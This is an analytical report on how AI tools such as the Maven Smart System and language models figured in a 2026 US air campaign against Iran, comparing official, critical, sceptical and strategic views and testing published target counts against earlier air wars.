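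Agents can have a good deal of autonomy, but Stanley's examples were searching federal law to meet legislative requirements and answering questions about the law of armed conflict. He listed GenAI.mil among the department's office projects and did not mention it in his account of Operation Epic Fury. GenAI.mil has so many users that some people working on the war almost certainly used it to draft memos or summarize documents, but Stanley's testimony doesn't support counting it among the targeting systems.

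ChatGPT and Grok were also unavailable on the platform during the first 38 days. Google's Gemini was already there, but *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the other two didn't join until 31 August. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) says the military version of ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. The kind of intelligence Conley's team was handling would not be allowed on it.

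### Grok inside Maven

A government version of Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also runs inside MSS. This became public through a lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over air pollution from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power two xAI data centers. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and filed a sworn statement from Stanley about Grok's military value.

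News outlets disagree about what Stanley said. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that US forces had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days, and Common Dreams also credited Grok. But Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* apply the same quote to MSS as a whole, although their headlines name Grok.

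The broader reading fits better with what Stanley had told Congress a month earlier, when he credited MSS and the War Data Platform with enabling the strikes on 13,000 targets and did not mention Grok. In the court statement he said Grok had made operations much more efficient, so he clearly meant to give it some credit. But he was also helping the government defend Grok's power supply, which gave him a reason to stress the model's importance.

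Stanley listed targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment among the missions that Grok supports in MSS, but he didn't explain how anyone had used it in combat. He said in June that Grok "is deployed" there, which doesn't establish that it was already running in the first four days of the war. He also said that MSS users process nearly two billion tokens (about 1.5 billion words) a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. That figure covers all their AI use on the network, and most of it could be summaries of reports.

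### How much military AI is for choosing targets?

Scott Bade, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that most of the military's AI is bureaucratic and operational, though he gave no figures. He called the Pentagon "a giant office building" and said it mainly uses AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, run logistics and move supplies more efficiently.

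Stanley's testimony supports this. In May, MSS had just over 50,000 users, while GenAI.mil had about 24 times as many. Not all MSS users were choosing targets, since MSS also held Transcom's cargo apps. People who use AI for targeting are probably a small share of military AI users.

But headcount is a crude measure, because a clerk who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as an officer who works in MSS all day. Most of GenAI.mil's users may also have had nothing to do with Iran, so targeting could still account for a large share of the AI that US forces used in the war.

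Work that doesn't involve choosing targets can also affect how many the military can attack. Conley's warnings may have kept Reapers flying, and those Reapers later destroyed targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly argue that software that lets artillery units fire sooner also makes them run out of ammunition sooner, unless resupply speeds up too. The planning cycle for air strikes still needs 72 hours of lead time. They propose AI tools for both problems, but as of July 2026 those tools didn't exist. They think writing the software would be easier than getting the data, much of which is in individual units' spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides.

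## Four views of what AI did in the war

People who agree on which AI systems US forces used against Iran still disagree about what those systems changed. The Pentagon and Palantir say AI made American commanders faster and more accurate. Critics who study civilian harm say the speed made mistakes harder to catch. Some sceptics think AI explains much less of the campaign than either group supposes. Some strategists think the people running the campaign measured the wrong thing. Hardly anyone has set out any of these views in full, so readers have to piece them together from speeches, interviews and essays.

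### The Pentagon and Palantir

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January, seven weeks before the war. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force, called military AI a race and concluded that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

The speed he wanted was mostly in adopting AI. He wanted troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by law, and he wanted to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and hiring. Within 180 days, new contracts for AI services had to allow "any lawful use". But one of the memo's seven showcase projects, Agent Network, was directly about combat, and was meant to develop AI agents for everything from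 campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He asked for monthly figures on how quickly projects deployed AI, but not for any count of targeting errors or harm to civilians.

Admiral Cooper made a similar case about combat decisions after the war began. In a video released on 11 March, U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM Commander Provides Update on Operation Epic Fury* (2026), he said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". He also said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April, he told a Pentagon briefing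 that humans were "always in the loop", as New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would look back on Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). He told Bloomberg TV that software would matter so much because targeting is "a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process", even though it sounds like shooting.

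Together, these statements make the following argument:

1. The side that decides faster can destroy the other side's forces before they fire, move or hide.
2. Choosing targets mostly means collecting and comparing information, which used to take hours or days.
3. AI tools can do much of that work in seconds.
4. People still make every final decision about what to attack and when.
5. People and machines both make mistakes, but each can catch some of the other's.
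6. So AI let American commanders act faster than Iran could react, while people stayed in control and made fewer mistakes than they would have made alone.

The idea that people and machines can check each other comes from Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He told a technology conference that machines should do the fast processing while a person supplies context, military skill and an understanding of the law. According to Breaking Defense, he called this the team he was "trying to implement", so he was describing a goal for the software more than a finding about Iran.

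The Pentagon has published more about how much its staff used MSS than about how well it worked. During the campaign, use rose 38 percent month over month on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, reaching about 20 billion tokens on one day. *AI at war* (Pigman 2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment when a reporter asked in April how Maven was performing in Iran.

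Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, makes the boldest claims. According to Pigman, he has argued that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. He told CNBC that the military could now target "more precisely, quickly, and accurately", Asianet Newsable reports. At Palantir's March conference he said that every operation that had crushed an enemy while killing few innocent people had involved software, and that Palantir was "in every single one of those fights", as quoted in heise's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*. Even if that is true, it proves little, because modern armies also use software in operations that kill many civilians. To show that software made the difference, Karp would need to compare similar operations with and without it.

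Some outsiders accept much of the official case. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Patricia Brennan, the Air Force officer writing for The Washington Institute, credits AI with speeding up targeting and making aircrews safer, but she wants analysts to know when to question its recommendations.

### Critics concerned with civilian harm

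Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, agrees that US forces could not have kept up such a pace without Maven, but the pace worries him. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (2026), he argues that shortening the kill chain means removing steps that slow people down. Some of those steps, such as copying data between spreadsheets, wasted time, but others, such as requiring a sign-off before a target moved to the next stage, gave someone a chance to catch a mistake.

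The critics' argument goes like this:

1. Someone has to check that the intelligence about a target is correct and current, and checking takes time.
2. Shortening the kill chain cuts that time and removes some of the sign-offs.
3. An officer who has about a minute to review a file that looks complete will tend to approve it.
4. False assumptions therefore get through, and a single flaw in the software or its data can affect many targets.
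5. When software, analysts and officers have all contributed to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.
6. So faster targeting leads to more mistakes and more civilian deaths, and it becomes harder to hold anyone to account.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worries that it could make human approval "a mere formality". Feldstein's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. He writes that Israeli personnel had as little as 20 seconds to authorize some of its targets, and that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. On a panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, he said that the American error rate in Iran was either classified or something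 nobody had worked out.

The critics can be right even if AI makes people better at judging each target. Suppose a staff picks 100 targets a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. New software halves the error rate to 1 percent but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day. The staff now makes ten mistakes a day instead of two. The human-machine team would make fewer errors per target, as Stanley argues, but more civilians would be in danger, as Feldstein argues.

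Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on speed alone. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". If AI only copies what staff already do, it can make such errors happen faster. But Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also says militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. His view puts much of the blame on the militaries that buy the software, and implies that different software could make strikes safer.

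Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more pessimistic about the technology. Anthropic has said its models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Khlaaf replies in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) that they then aren't reliable enough for decision support either. She argues that often the only difference between the two is a person in the middle, whose judgment is likely to be affected by automation bias.

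*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), from Airwars, an organization that records civilian casualties, examines US forces' use of Maven in earlier conflicts. It found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. It also describes the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. One of Maven's detectors picked up a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. A survivor who lost an arm said he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the detector was right that there was a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it.

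Outsiders can find it hard to establish even whether AI was involved in a strike. The military holds the records of what its software did, so they depend heavily on its answers. Airwars, for example, asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused an error in a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson answered that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in the targeting process.

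Another objection doesn't depend on mistakes. Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli legal scholar, writes in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that AI lets militaries generate more lawful targets, and do it faster. Every strike might pass legal review, yet the total harm could far exceed what people previously had in mind. Feldstein thinks this threatens the principle of restraint behind the laws of war.

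### Sceptics about AI's importance

Other writers doubt that AI deserves so much credit or blame. Their case starts from how a long-planned air campaign works:

1. Many of the targets were fixed sites that American staff had put in a database long before the war.
2. Destroying them took aircraft, missiles, crews and fuel, which software can't supply.
3. Much of what MSS does is ordinary data management, and its object detectors are older than the language models in the headlines.
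4. Mistakes such as the bombing of the Minab school have causes that armies knew well before AI, including outdated records and too few people to check them.
5. Companies and critics both keep AI at the center of the story, which draws attention away from everything else.
6. So planning, military forces and bureaucracy explain most of what happened, and the people who ran them are responsible for it.

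The sceptical argument combines points from several people. Those about old target lists and data management come mostly from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years. He told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the Minab school was probably part of a "standing target deck" and that people had failed to catch the mistake. He added that he didn't have many facts about the strike and was relying on 36 years of military experience. He also thought it fair to ask how much of MSS is AI and how much is just software for combining and matching data.

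The importance of massed forces is harder to judge. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, the United States and Israel probably flew more attack sorties on 28 February than the United States did on the first day of serious fighting in either 1991 or 2003, when it flew about 1,300. That took a lot of aircraft, whatever software the planners had. But the United States had much larger forces deployed in the two earlier wars, so the sceptics have to explain how smaller forces could have flown more sorties.

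Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by the scholar and former Navy intelligence officer Jon Lindsay, stresses the organization that uses the software. Lindsay points out that Claude is only a few years old, but the United States could use it in war only because of decades of investment and experience. Another military without that background could buy the same model and get little use from it.

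In Artificial Bureaucracy, Kevin Baker uses Lindsay's earlier research to show how a targeting bureaucracy can fail without AI. During the 1999 Kosovo war, CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav government office but not its coordinates. They worked out a location from three outdated maps, and the strike hit the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists. The State Department knew the embassy had recently moved, but the military's database still had the old location. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before, which made the file look well supported.

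Baker also argues that critics, as well as sellers, keep attention on AI. He borrows the scholar Morgan Ames's idea of a "charismatic" technology, one that draws attention and credit away from everything around it. Palantir has an obvious commercial interest in calling Iran the first war driven by AI. But in Baker's view, critics who ask whether Claude hallucinated also keep the argument on Claude, which leaves them less time to ask who authorized the war or decided to speed up targeting. He writes that calling the result an AI problem gives the people who made those decisions "a place to hide".

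### Strategic critics

One can accept all of the Pentagon's case and still think the campaign was a poor way to win a war. Shashank Joshi, quoted by Defense One, sees "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. A causal mechanism here would be an account of why destroying a particular set of targets should make Iran concede something the United States wanted.

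The argument is short:

1. The military uses targeting software mainly to find and strike as many valuable targets as possible, as quickly as possible.
2. Commanders who measure progress by targets struck will look for more targets to strike.
3. Striking a target helps to win a war only if its loss brings the war's aims closer.
4. The software doesn't work out whether it will, and American leaders assumed that it would.
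5. So the number of targets struck can keep rising without bringing victory any nearer.

Feldstein makes the same case, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran had surprised them. By July, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, though the war continued.

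Shanahan answered boasts about hitting a thousand targets a day by asking what the targets were for. He said ten would be enough if hitting them brought down the regime. In every American war, he has seen staff work through the planned targets in about two weeks, after which commanders start telling them to find more. That pressure may grow if AI can always supply more targets.

Baker's history of air power includes an extreme case of a military judging a system by its own output. In the late 1960s the United States scattered about 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, and computers used the signals to direct air strikes. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in North Vietnam.

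Cooper responds that the campaign met its military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region beyond its borders, according to The Washington Institute. He and the strategic critics therefore disagree partly about what the objectives were. Damaging Iran's forces is much easier than getting its government to accept American terms.

### Where the views overlap

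Feldstein belongs with both the critics of civilian harm and the strategic critics. The two criticisms are compatible because a rushed campaign can kill people by mistake and also fail to achieve its aims. He also shares the Pentagon's belief that AI made the pace possible, which the sceptics try to cast doubt on with many of their points.

Baker is sceptical about AI but also thinks it endangered civilians. Those views are hard to combine, since a technology that changed little can't have done much harm, but he applies them to different systems. He thinks Claude, the language model, hardly mattered, but that Maven, by cutting the time and the number of people involved, removed the arguments in which someone might have noticed a mistake. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* takes a similar position. It attributes the Minab strike to human error and says military algorithms are decades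 old, but it describes the pace in Iran as new and raises the concern that militaries are giving up deliberation to achieve it.

Shanahan's view is the hardest to classify. He blames people for Minab, fears that officers under pressure will approve targets without scrutiny, and doubts the value of counting targets. But like Stanley, he also hopes that people and machines will do better together than either would alone, and he says he would like more evidence for this.

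### The questions that divide them

Five days into the war, Feldstein, writing in Hendrix and colleagues, listed what he wanted to find out about the American target lists. The public still doesn't know most of it. Eight months into the war, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and protecting civilians.

If nearly all of the 13,000 targets were already in the database on 27 February, rather than found by the software, the sceptics are right about where the targets came from. Even so, MSS may have sped up everything that came next.

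Cooper's assurance that people made the final decisions leaves out how long they spent checking each target and how often they rejected one. A low rejection rate could mean either that the lists were good or that nobody was really checking them.

That makes the error rate important. Shanahan wants the military to compare people working alone, machines working alone and the two together, which would test Stanley's claim directly. The comparison would need to measure both the share of targets that were wrong and the total number of wrong targets, since AI could lower one and raise the other.

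Someone also has to decide which strikes were mistakes. In March, Feldstein asked whether it was appropriate for AI models to assess strikes they had helped plan. Lewis's test is whether anyone checks for mistakes at all. O'Connor reports that in late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its Minab investigation.

The strategic critics most want to know what Iran did differently because it lost those targets, and they could have all this information and still not know that.

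## Whether AI explains the pace of the opening strikes

Most claims about AI's effect on the war start from the fact that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ asked how they managed it in *'Tech bros are going to war'* (2026), and answered that this was "an AI-enabled war". Pigman wrote that readers could assume Maven had played a central role in the pace. Both inferred AI's role from the speed of the strikes. Katrina Manson, who spent years reporting on Maven, was more careful. She told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that US forces were using Maven in combat on a larger scale than ever before, but that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

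### What US forces reported hitting

CENTCOM mostly published running totals, so the daily rates have to be calculated by subtracting one total from the next. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day figure at a briefing on 2 March, transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Admiral Cooper reported nearly 2,000 targets a day later, according to Malay Mail (2026), and more than 5,500 on 11 March, according to DefenseScoop. He reported more than 10,000 in a video on 25 March, according to Iran International's *US hit over 10,000 targets in Iran, CENTCOM commander says* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 13,000 on 6 April.

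| Time since the start | US targets so far | Average per day since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 days | 2,000 | 333 |
| 11 days | 5,500 | 500 |
| 25 days | 10,000 | 321 |
| 37 days | 13,000 | 250 |

CENTCOM rounded these totals, so the averages are approximate. Even the first-day count is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post (2026) interpreted CENTCOM's early updates as 900 targets on the first day, 300 on the second and 500 on the third. On either count, the pace fell by about two-thirds or more on the second day.

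The 13,000 targets average about 342 a day over the whole 38 days, but some days were much busier. US forces carried out more than 800 strikes on the last night alone, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). The official total was "more than 13,000" both before and after that night, so either the final number was somewhat higher or many of those strikes hit targets CENTCOM had already counted.

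The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) breaks the total down by type: command and control (over 2,000), air defenses (at least 1,500), the defense industry (1,450), attack drones (about 800), mine systems (over 700), naval targets (over 600) and ballistic missiles (over 450). These add up to about 7,500. The White House did not present the list as complete, but some 5,500 targets, over 40 percent of the total, are left undescribed.

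Caine said more than 4,000 of the targets were dynamic, which the Department of War explains as targets that appear once aircraft are already in the air. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* quotes him as saying that forces "immediately addressed" them through rapid command systems. Fast software is most obviously useful against such targets. The other roughly 9,000 were therefore planned in advance, but Caine didn't say whether that was years before or the previous day.

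### Keeping the Israeli count separate

Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, and several of the most remarkable totals combine both countries' strikes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, February 28, 2026* (2026) says an unnamed US official told Fox News that the combined force had made nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. That number is easy to confuse with CENTCOM's own first-day count.

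The two militaries also seem to define "target" differently. Israel's final figure was about 4,000 targets, but i24NEWS's *Over 18,000 bombs and 4,000 targets hit* reports more than 10,800 separate strike points within them. A later article in The Jerusalem Post (2026) explains that a single Israeli target can be a whole base with several buildings.

American targets were probably smaller. Cooper said the first 2,000 or so had taken just over 2,000 munitions. For the whole campaign, Shoval (2026), in *IDF Sums Up War in Iran and Lebanon*, gives 17,000 American munitions, or about 1.3 per target, though that figure may leave out missiles the Navy fired. One bomb doesn't destroy a base, so most of the 13,000 must have been single buildings, launchers or other pieces of equipment. (Caine's remark on 2 March that US forces had already delivered "tens of thousands" of pieces of ordnance doesn't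 fit either figure.)

The Pentagon itself appears to have mixed units, probably by adding Israeli strike points to American targets. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by Cancian and Park of CSIS, cites Pentagon officials who said the United States and Israel had together struck over 15,000 targets by day 14. The American share was then about 6,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). That leaves about 9,000 for Israel, more than twice what Israel counted for the entire war.

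### How the pace compares with earlier wars

The best-known comparison, Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), came out a week into the war. It used figures released by the American and Israeli militaries to estimate that the two countries had hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, and concluded that this was far more than in any recent campaign by either country.

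Half of that estimate is an extrapolation. The United States had declared about 2,000 targets, but Israel hadn't given a total, so Airwars took the 500 targets Israel announced on the first day and assumed Israel kept up that rate. Airwars disclosed this and warned that militaries have no common standard for reporting targets, strikes and munitions.

The table below uses Airwars' figures for the earlier campaigns, except for Iraq in 2003, and shows the United States alone for 2026.

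| Campaign | Attacker | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 2026, first 4 days | US | 2,000 | 500 |
| Iran 2026, 38 days | US | 13,000 | 342 |
| Gaza 2023, first 23 days | Israel | 11,000 | 478 |
| Lebanon, September 2024, first day | Israel | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Iran, June 2025, 12 days | Israel | 900 | 75 |
| Yemen 2025, 52 days | US | 1,000 | 19 |
| Islamic State, first 6 months | US-led coalition | 3,000 | 16 |
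| Iraq 2003, 30 days | US-led coalition | 19,898 aim points | 663 |

Airwars compared the first four days in Iran with an average over 23 days in Gaza. Air campaigns tend to start fast, so this makes Iran look more unusual than it was. Adding Israel's 4,000 targets to the American 13,000 gives an average of about 447 a day over 38 days, slightly below Gaza's. In Lebanon, Israel alone hit more targets in one day than the United States did on 28 February. Its pilots had a much shorter flight, and later that week the number had dropped to 280 a day.

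Airwars mostly set aside the older wars in Iraq because they involved large ground forces. It noted that the 1991 air campaign opened with strikes on 150 targets, and repeated the American claim that the first 24 hours in Iran were about double the scale of the first day of "shock and awe" in 2003. Cooper, who made the claim, didn't say what he was measuring. The U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) records nearly 1,000 strike sorties that day and hundreds of cruise missiles, but doesn't give the number of targets, so the claim is hard to check.

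The 2003 campaign as a whole is much better documented. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary that the air commander's staff put together within days, counts 19,898 aim points struck in 30 days. An aim point is the exact spot where a weapon should hit. The coalition used about three munitions for every two aim points, close to the American ratio of munitions to targets in 2026, so a 2003 aim point is probably similar to a 2026 target. By that measure, the Iraq campaign hit about 50 percent more targets than Operation Epic Fury and nearly twice as many per day, so Epic Fury was not the largest American air campaign of recent decades.

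The US campaign against Iran was almost certainly the largest conducted with AI assistance, but there have been few others. Maven did not exist when the US invaded Iraq in 2003, and the 2025 US campaign in Yemen was less than a tenth of the size.

The Yemen campaign is more useful as evidence about causes, because CENTCOM ran it too and already had MSS, yet hit about 19 targets a day. The pace was also slower than in the opening strikes when fighting with Iran resumed in July 2026. US forces struck about 90 targets on 8 July, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete Another Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026), and more than 300 over three nights, according to a later CENTCOM release. By then the stated aim was to protect shipping. A headquarters can evidently have the software and still strike slowly if it has fewer forces or fewer targets it wants to attack.

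The 2003 figures need one adjustment, which strengthens the case for AI. Nearly four-fifths of the aim points were in support of ground forces. For much of this work, pilots patrolled an area and attacked enemy units that they found or that soldiers pointed out, which takes less headquarters work than preparing a file on every building. Excluding those attacks leaves 4,306 aim points, or about 144 a day, and the 2026 average was 2.4 times that. If dynamic targets are also excluded from the 2026 total, because they resemble the attacks pilots made over Iraq, the ratio is about 1.6. The American staff may well have handled planned targets faster than their predecessors did, but these figures suggest they were only about twice as fast.

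### The tenfold claim

The tenfold increase that CSIS credits to MSS is much bigger than that, but its explainer gives no calculation. The likely source is an unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, who told her that computer vision had taken the United States from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models had since raised the number to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) repeats the 1,000 and 5,000 figures, but describes them as the number of targets the system could "process".

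The claim is wrong if it refers to how many targets US forces could strike, because they and their allies struck an average of 663 aim points a day for a month during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Target processing did not limit them to 100 a day either. Staff in that war received 30,542 nominations and put 25,240 aim points on the approved list, or about 840 for each day of the campaign. This work required nearly 2,000 people in the air operations center alone. Maven may have greatly reduced the number of staff needed, but that would not mean it let US forces hit ten times as many targets.

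The official may have meant something narrower, such as how many targets analysts could find and confirm in new satellite images. A tenfold improvement in that work is believable, but it can't be applied to a day when most of the targets came from an existing list.

US forces averaged 342 a day, about 7 percent of the 5,000 a day given for MSS. If MSS really could process that many, something other than the software limited the pace of the campaign.

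### What else made the first day possible

The target list is the most important alternative explanation. Caine told reporters that the operation was the culmination of months, "and in some cases, years", of planning against this particular set of targets. Cancian and Park also say that US forces worked from CENTCOM's long-standing list on the first day. Newman's *The Iraqi File* describes an earlier case, in which long preparation before the 2003 Iraq war helped American planners find weak points and choose weapons.

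AI could have improved the target list. Detectors could have flagged sites that had changed since an analyst last looked, and planners could have used MSS to match thousands of targets with weapons. But any such help came before 28 February, so the number of strikes on that day is weak evidence of how fast the software worked.

The United States had also spent 30 days moving forces to the region. According to Israel National News, Cooper put the total at more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighters and two aircraft carriers, as well as bombers, and called the buildup the largest in the Middle East in a generation. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion* also reports 14 destroyers, which can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

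This was still much smaller than the 2003 force, which had 1,801 aircraft and about 467,000 people. But The Economist's estimate that there were more first-day attack sorties than in 2003 includes Israeli sorties, and the Israeli military said it had used over 200 aircraft. Missiles also accounted for many of the strikes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) puts the number of Tomahawks fired at 375. If each hit a different target, they hit nearly a fifth of the first 2,000 targets.

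There is little sign that each flight achieved more than in the 2003 Iraq war. By 1 April CENTCOM had counted 12,300 targets and 13,000 combat flights, or about 0.95 targets per flight, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). Dudney's *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (2003) gives figures that work out to 0.96 aim points per fighter or bomber sortie over Iraq. The comparison is rough because CENTCOM doesn't define a combat flight, and the White House later gave a lower total of 10,200 sorties. If CENTCOM's number includes refueling tankers, the strike aircraft averaged more than 0.95 targets per flight.

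Weapon stocks both supported and limited the pace of the strikes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute rated 21 of the 35 types of munition it tracked as healthy, meaning the coalition had plenty left. That group included ordinary guided bombs but not long-range missiles. At the current rate of production, replacing the 375 Tomahawks would take 53 months. CNAS (2026) found the same contrast between bombs and missiles. The institute's overall estimate of 5,197 munitions, which includes air defense missiles, looks too low, since Israel said it alone had dropped more than 5,000 bombs in about the same period, but the contrast doesn't depend on that total.

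Cheap bombs are only useful if aircraft can get close enough to drop them. American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 had already greatly weakened Iran's air defenses, according to OPB's *What to know about the new US-Israel attacks on Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israel's first wave on 28 February hit what looked like dozens of radars and anti-aircraft sites. Two days later Caine said the coalition had local air superiority. Israel also handled the strikes on most of western, northern and central Iran, so US forces could concentrate on the south and the sea.

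It is harder to say how much Israeli intelligence added to the American target list, because neither government has said how many of the targets American forces struck came from Israel. Caine said the timing of the attack depended on a "trigger event" that Israeli forces carried out with help from American intelligence agencies. So the two countries were sharing intelligence closely, and they used it to decide when to start the war.

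### What the fall after the first day implies

All these causes can be put into one simple model. The number of targets struck in a day can't be higher than the lowest of three numbers:

- the targets that are ready to attack
- the attacks that the available forces can carry out
- the attacks for which commanders are willing to spend weapons

Targeting software mainly increases the number of targets ready to strike. If forces can carry out 400 attacks but only 200 targets are ready, doubling the number of ready targets doubles the number of strikes. If 1,000 targets are already ready, preparing another 1,000 adds no strikes.

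All three numbers were unusually high on 28 February because the staff had years of files, the crews were rested and the ships had full magazines. The next day strikes dropped by two-thirds, although CENTCOM had the same software and fresh images of Iran. If the software's speed had limited the strikes, there would be no obvious reason for that drop.

Cancian and Park attribute the later changes in pace mostly to weapons and aircraft. They think commanders were saving Tomahawks and JASSMs, long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. The pace picked up between days 7 and 10, when American planes could fly over much of Iran and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because the planes needed maintenance and the crews needed rest. CENTCOM's totals suggest the lower end of that range, and fewer than 300 a day by April.

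Their last explanation is that the original target list was probably running out, and new targets take time because someone has to identify them, validate them and plan the attack. Maven is supposed to speed up this work. If they are right, the work was still slow enough to hold back the campaign.

AI may still have done a lot, depending on the size of the original target list, which CENTCOM has not published. Suppose the list had 5,000 usable targets and US forces had struck all of them by day 10. They would then have needed another 8,000. Even if all 4,000 dynamic targets came after that point, the staff would have had to find and prepare about 4,000 more planned targets in four weeks, or around 140 a day. MSS could have helped with nearly every part of that work. But if the original list had 9,000 targets, the staff would have needed hardly any new planned ones, and the software would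 have contributed mainly to the dynamic strikes.

In both cases, AI probably made more difference in the third or fourth week than on the first day. Klare reports that officials valued Maven for how quickly it could select and reselect targets, which also suggests that it mattered more later, when US forces had to find what the first strikes had missed. But nearly everyone who argues that AI drove the pace cites the first 24 hours.

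### Records that would separate AI's share

CENTCOM should already have much of the evidence, since the MSS target board tracks each target from nomination to damage assessment. The most useful evidence would be when each of the 13,000 targets entered the database and who or what nominated it. If an analyst added a site in 2019, MSS didn't discover it, even if it later matched the site with a bomb.

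Preparing targets faster could have raised the total number of strikes if planes were flying fewer missions because the staff had no targets ready for them, but not if hundreds of approved targets were still waiting at the end of each day. The air tasking orders for the 38 days would show which was the case, and how often a shortage of missiles or tankers limited the strikes.

To judge whether AI sped up strikes on dynamic targets, CENTCOM could compare the times between detection, approval and attack with its times in Yemen, or with those from any hours when MSS was down. The usage figures the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense cannot replace this comparison, because they are only monthly changes and a single peak. Daily usage figures for each headquarters would at least show whether staff used the software most when they were striking the most targets.

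AI's help before the war would be the hardest part to measure. That would require comparing how long analysts took to check and update a target file before CENTCOM adopted MSS and in early 2026, and finding out whether they used the time they saved to check more files or only to add more targets.

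## What "1,000 targeting recommendations per hour" measures

The figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour started as a goal that Army leaders had for their own units, and it included decisions not to attack. Some accounts of the Iran war credit MSS with actually producing that many. At that rate, it would have needed 13 hours to propose as many targets as US forces struck in 38 days.

### How the goal became a result

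The figure appeared in August 2024 in Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps. She wrote that Army leaders "hope" the software will let firing units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, and she described these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets". An officer who rejects a flagged truck because the picture shows a tractor has therefore made one of the 1,000 decisions, as has an officer who accepts a missile launcher as a target.

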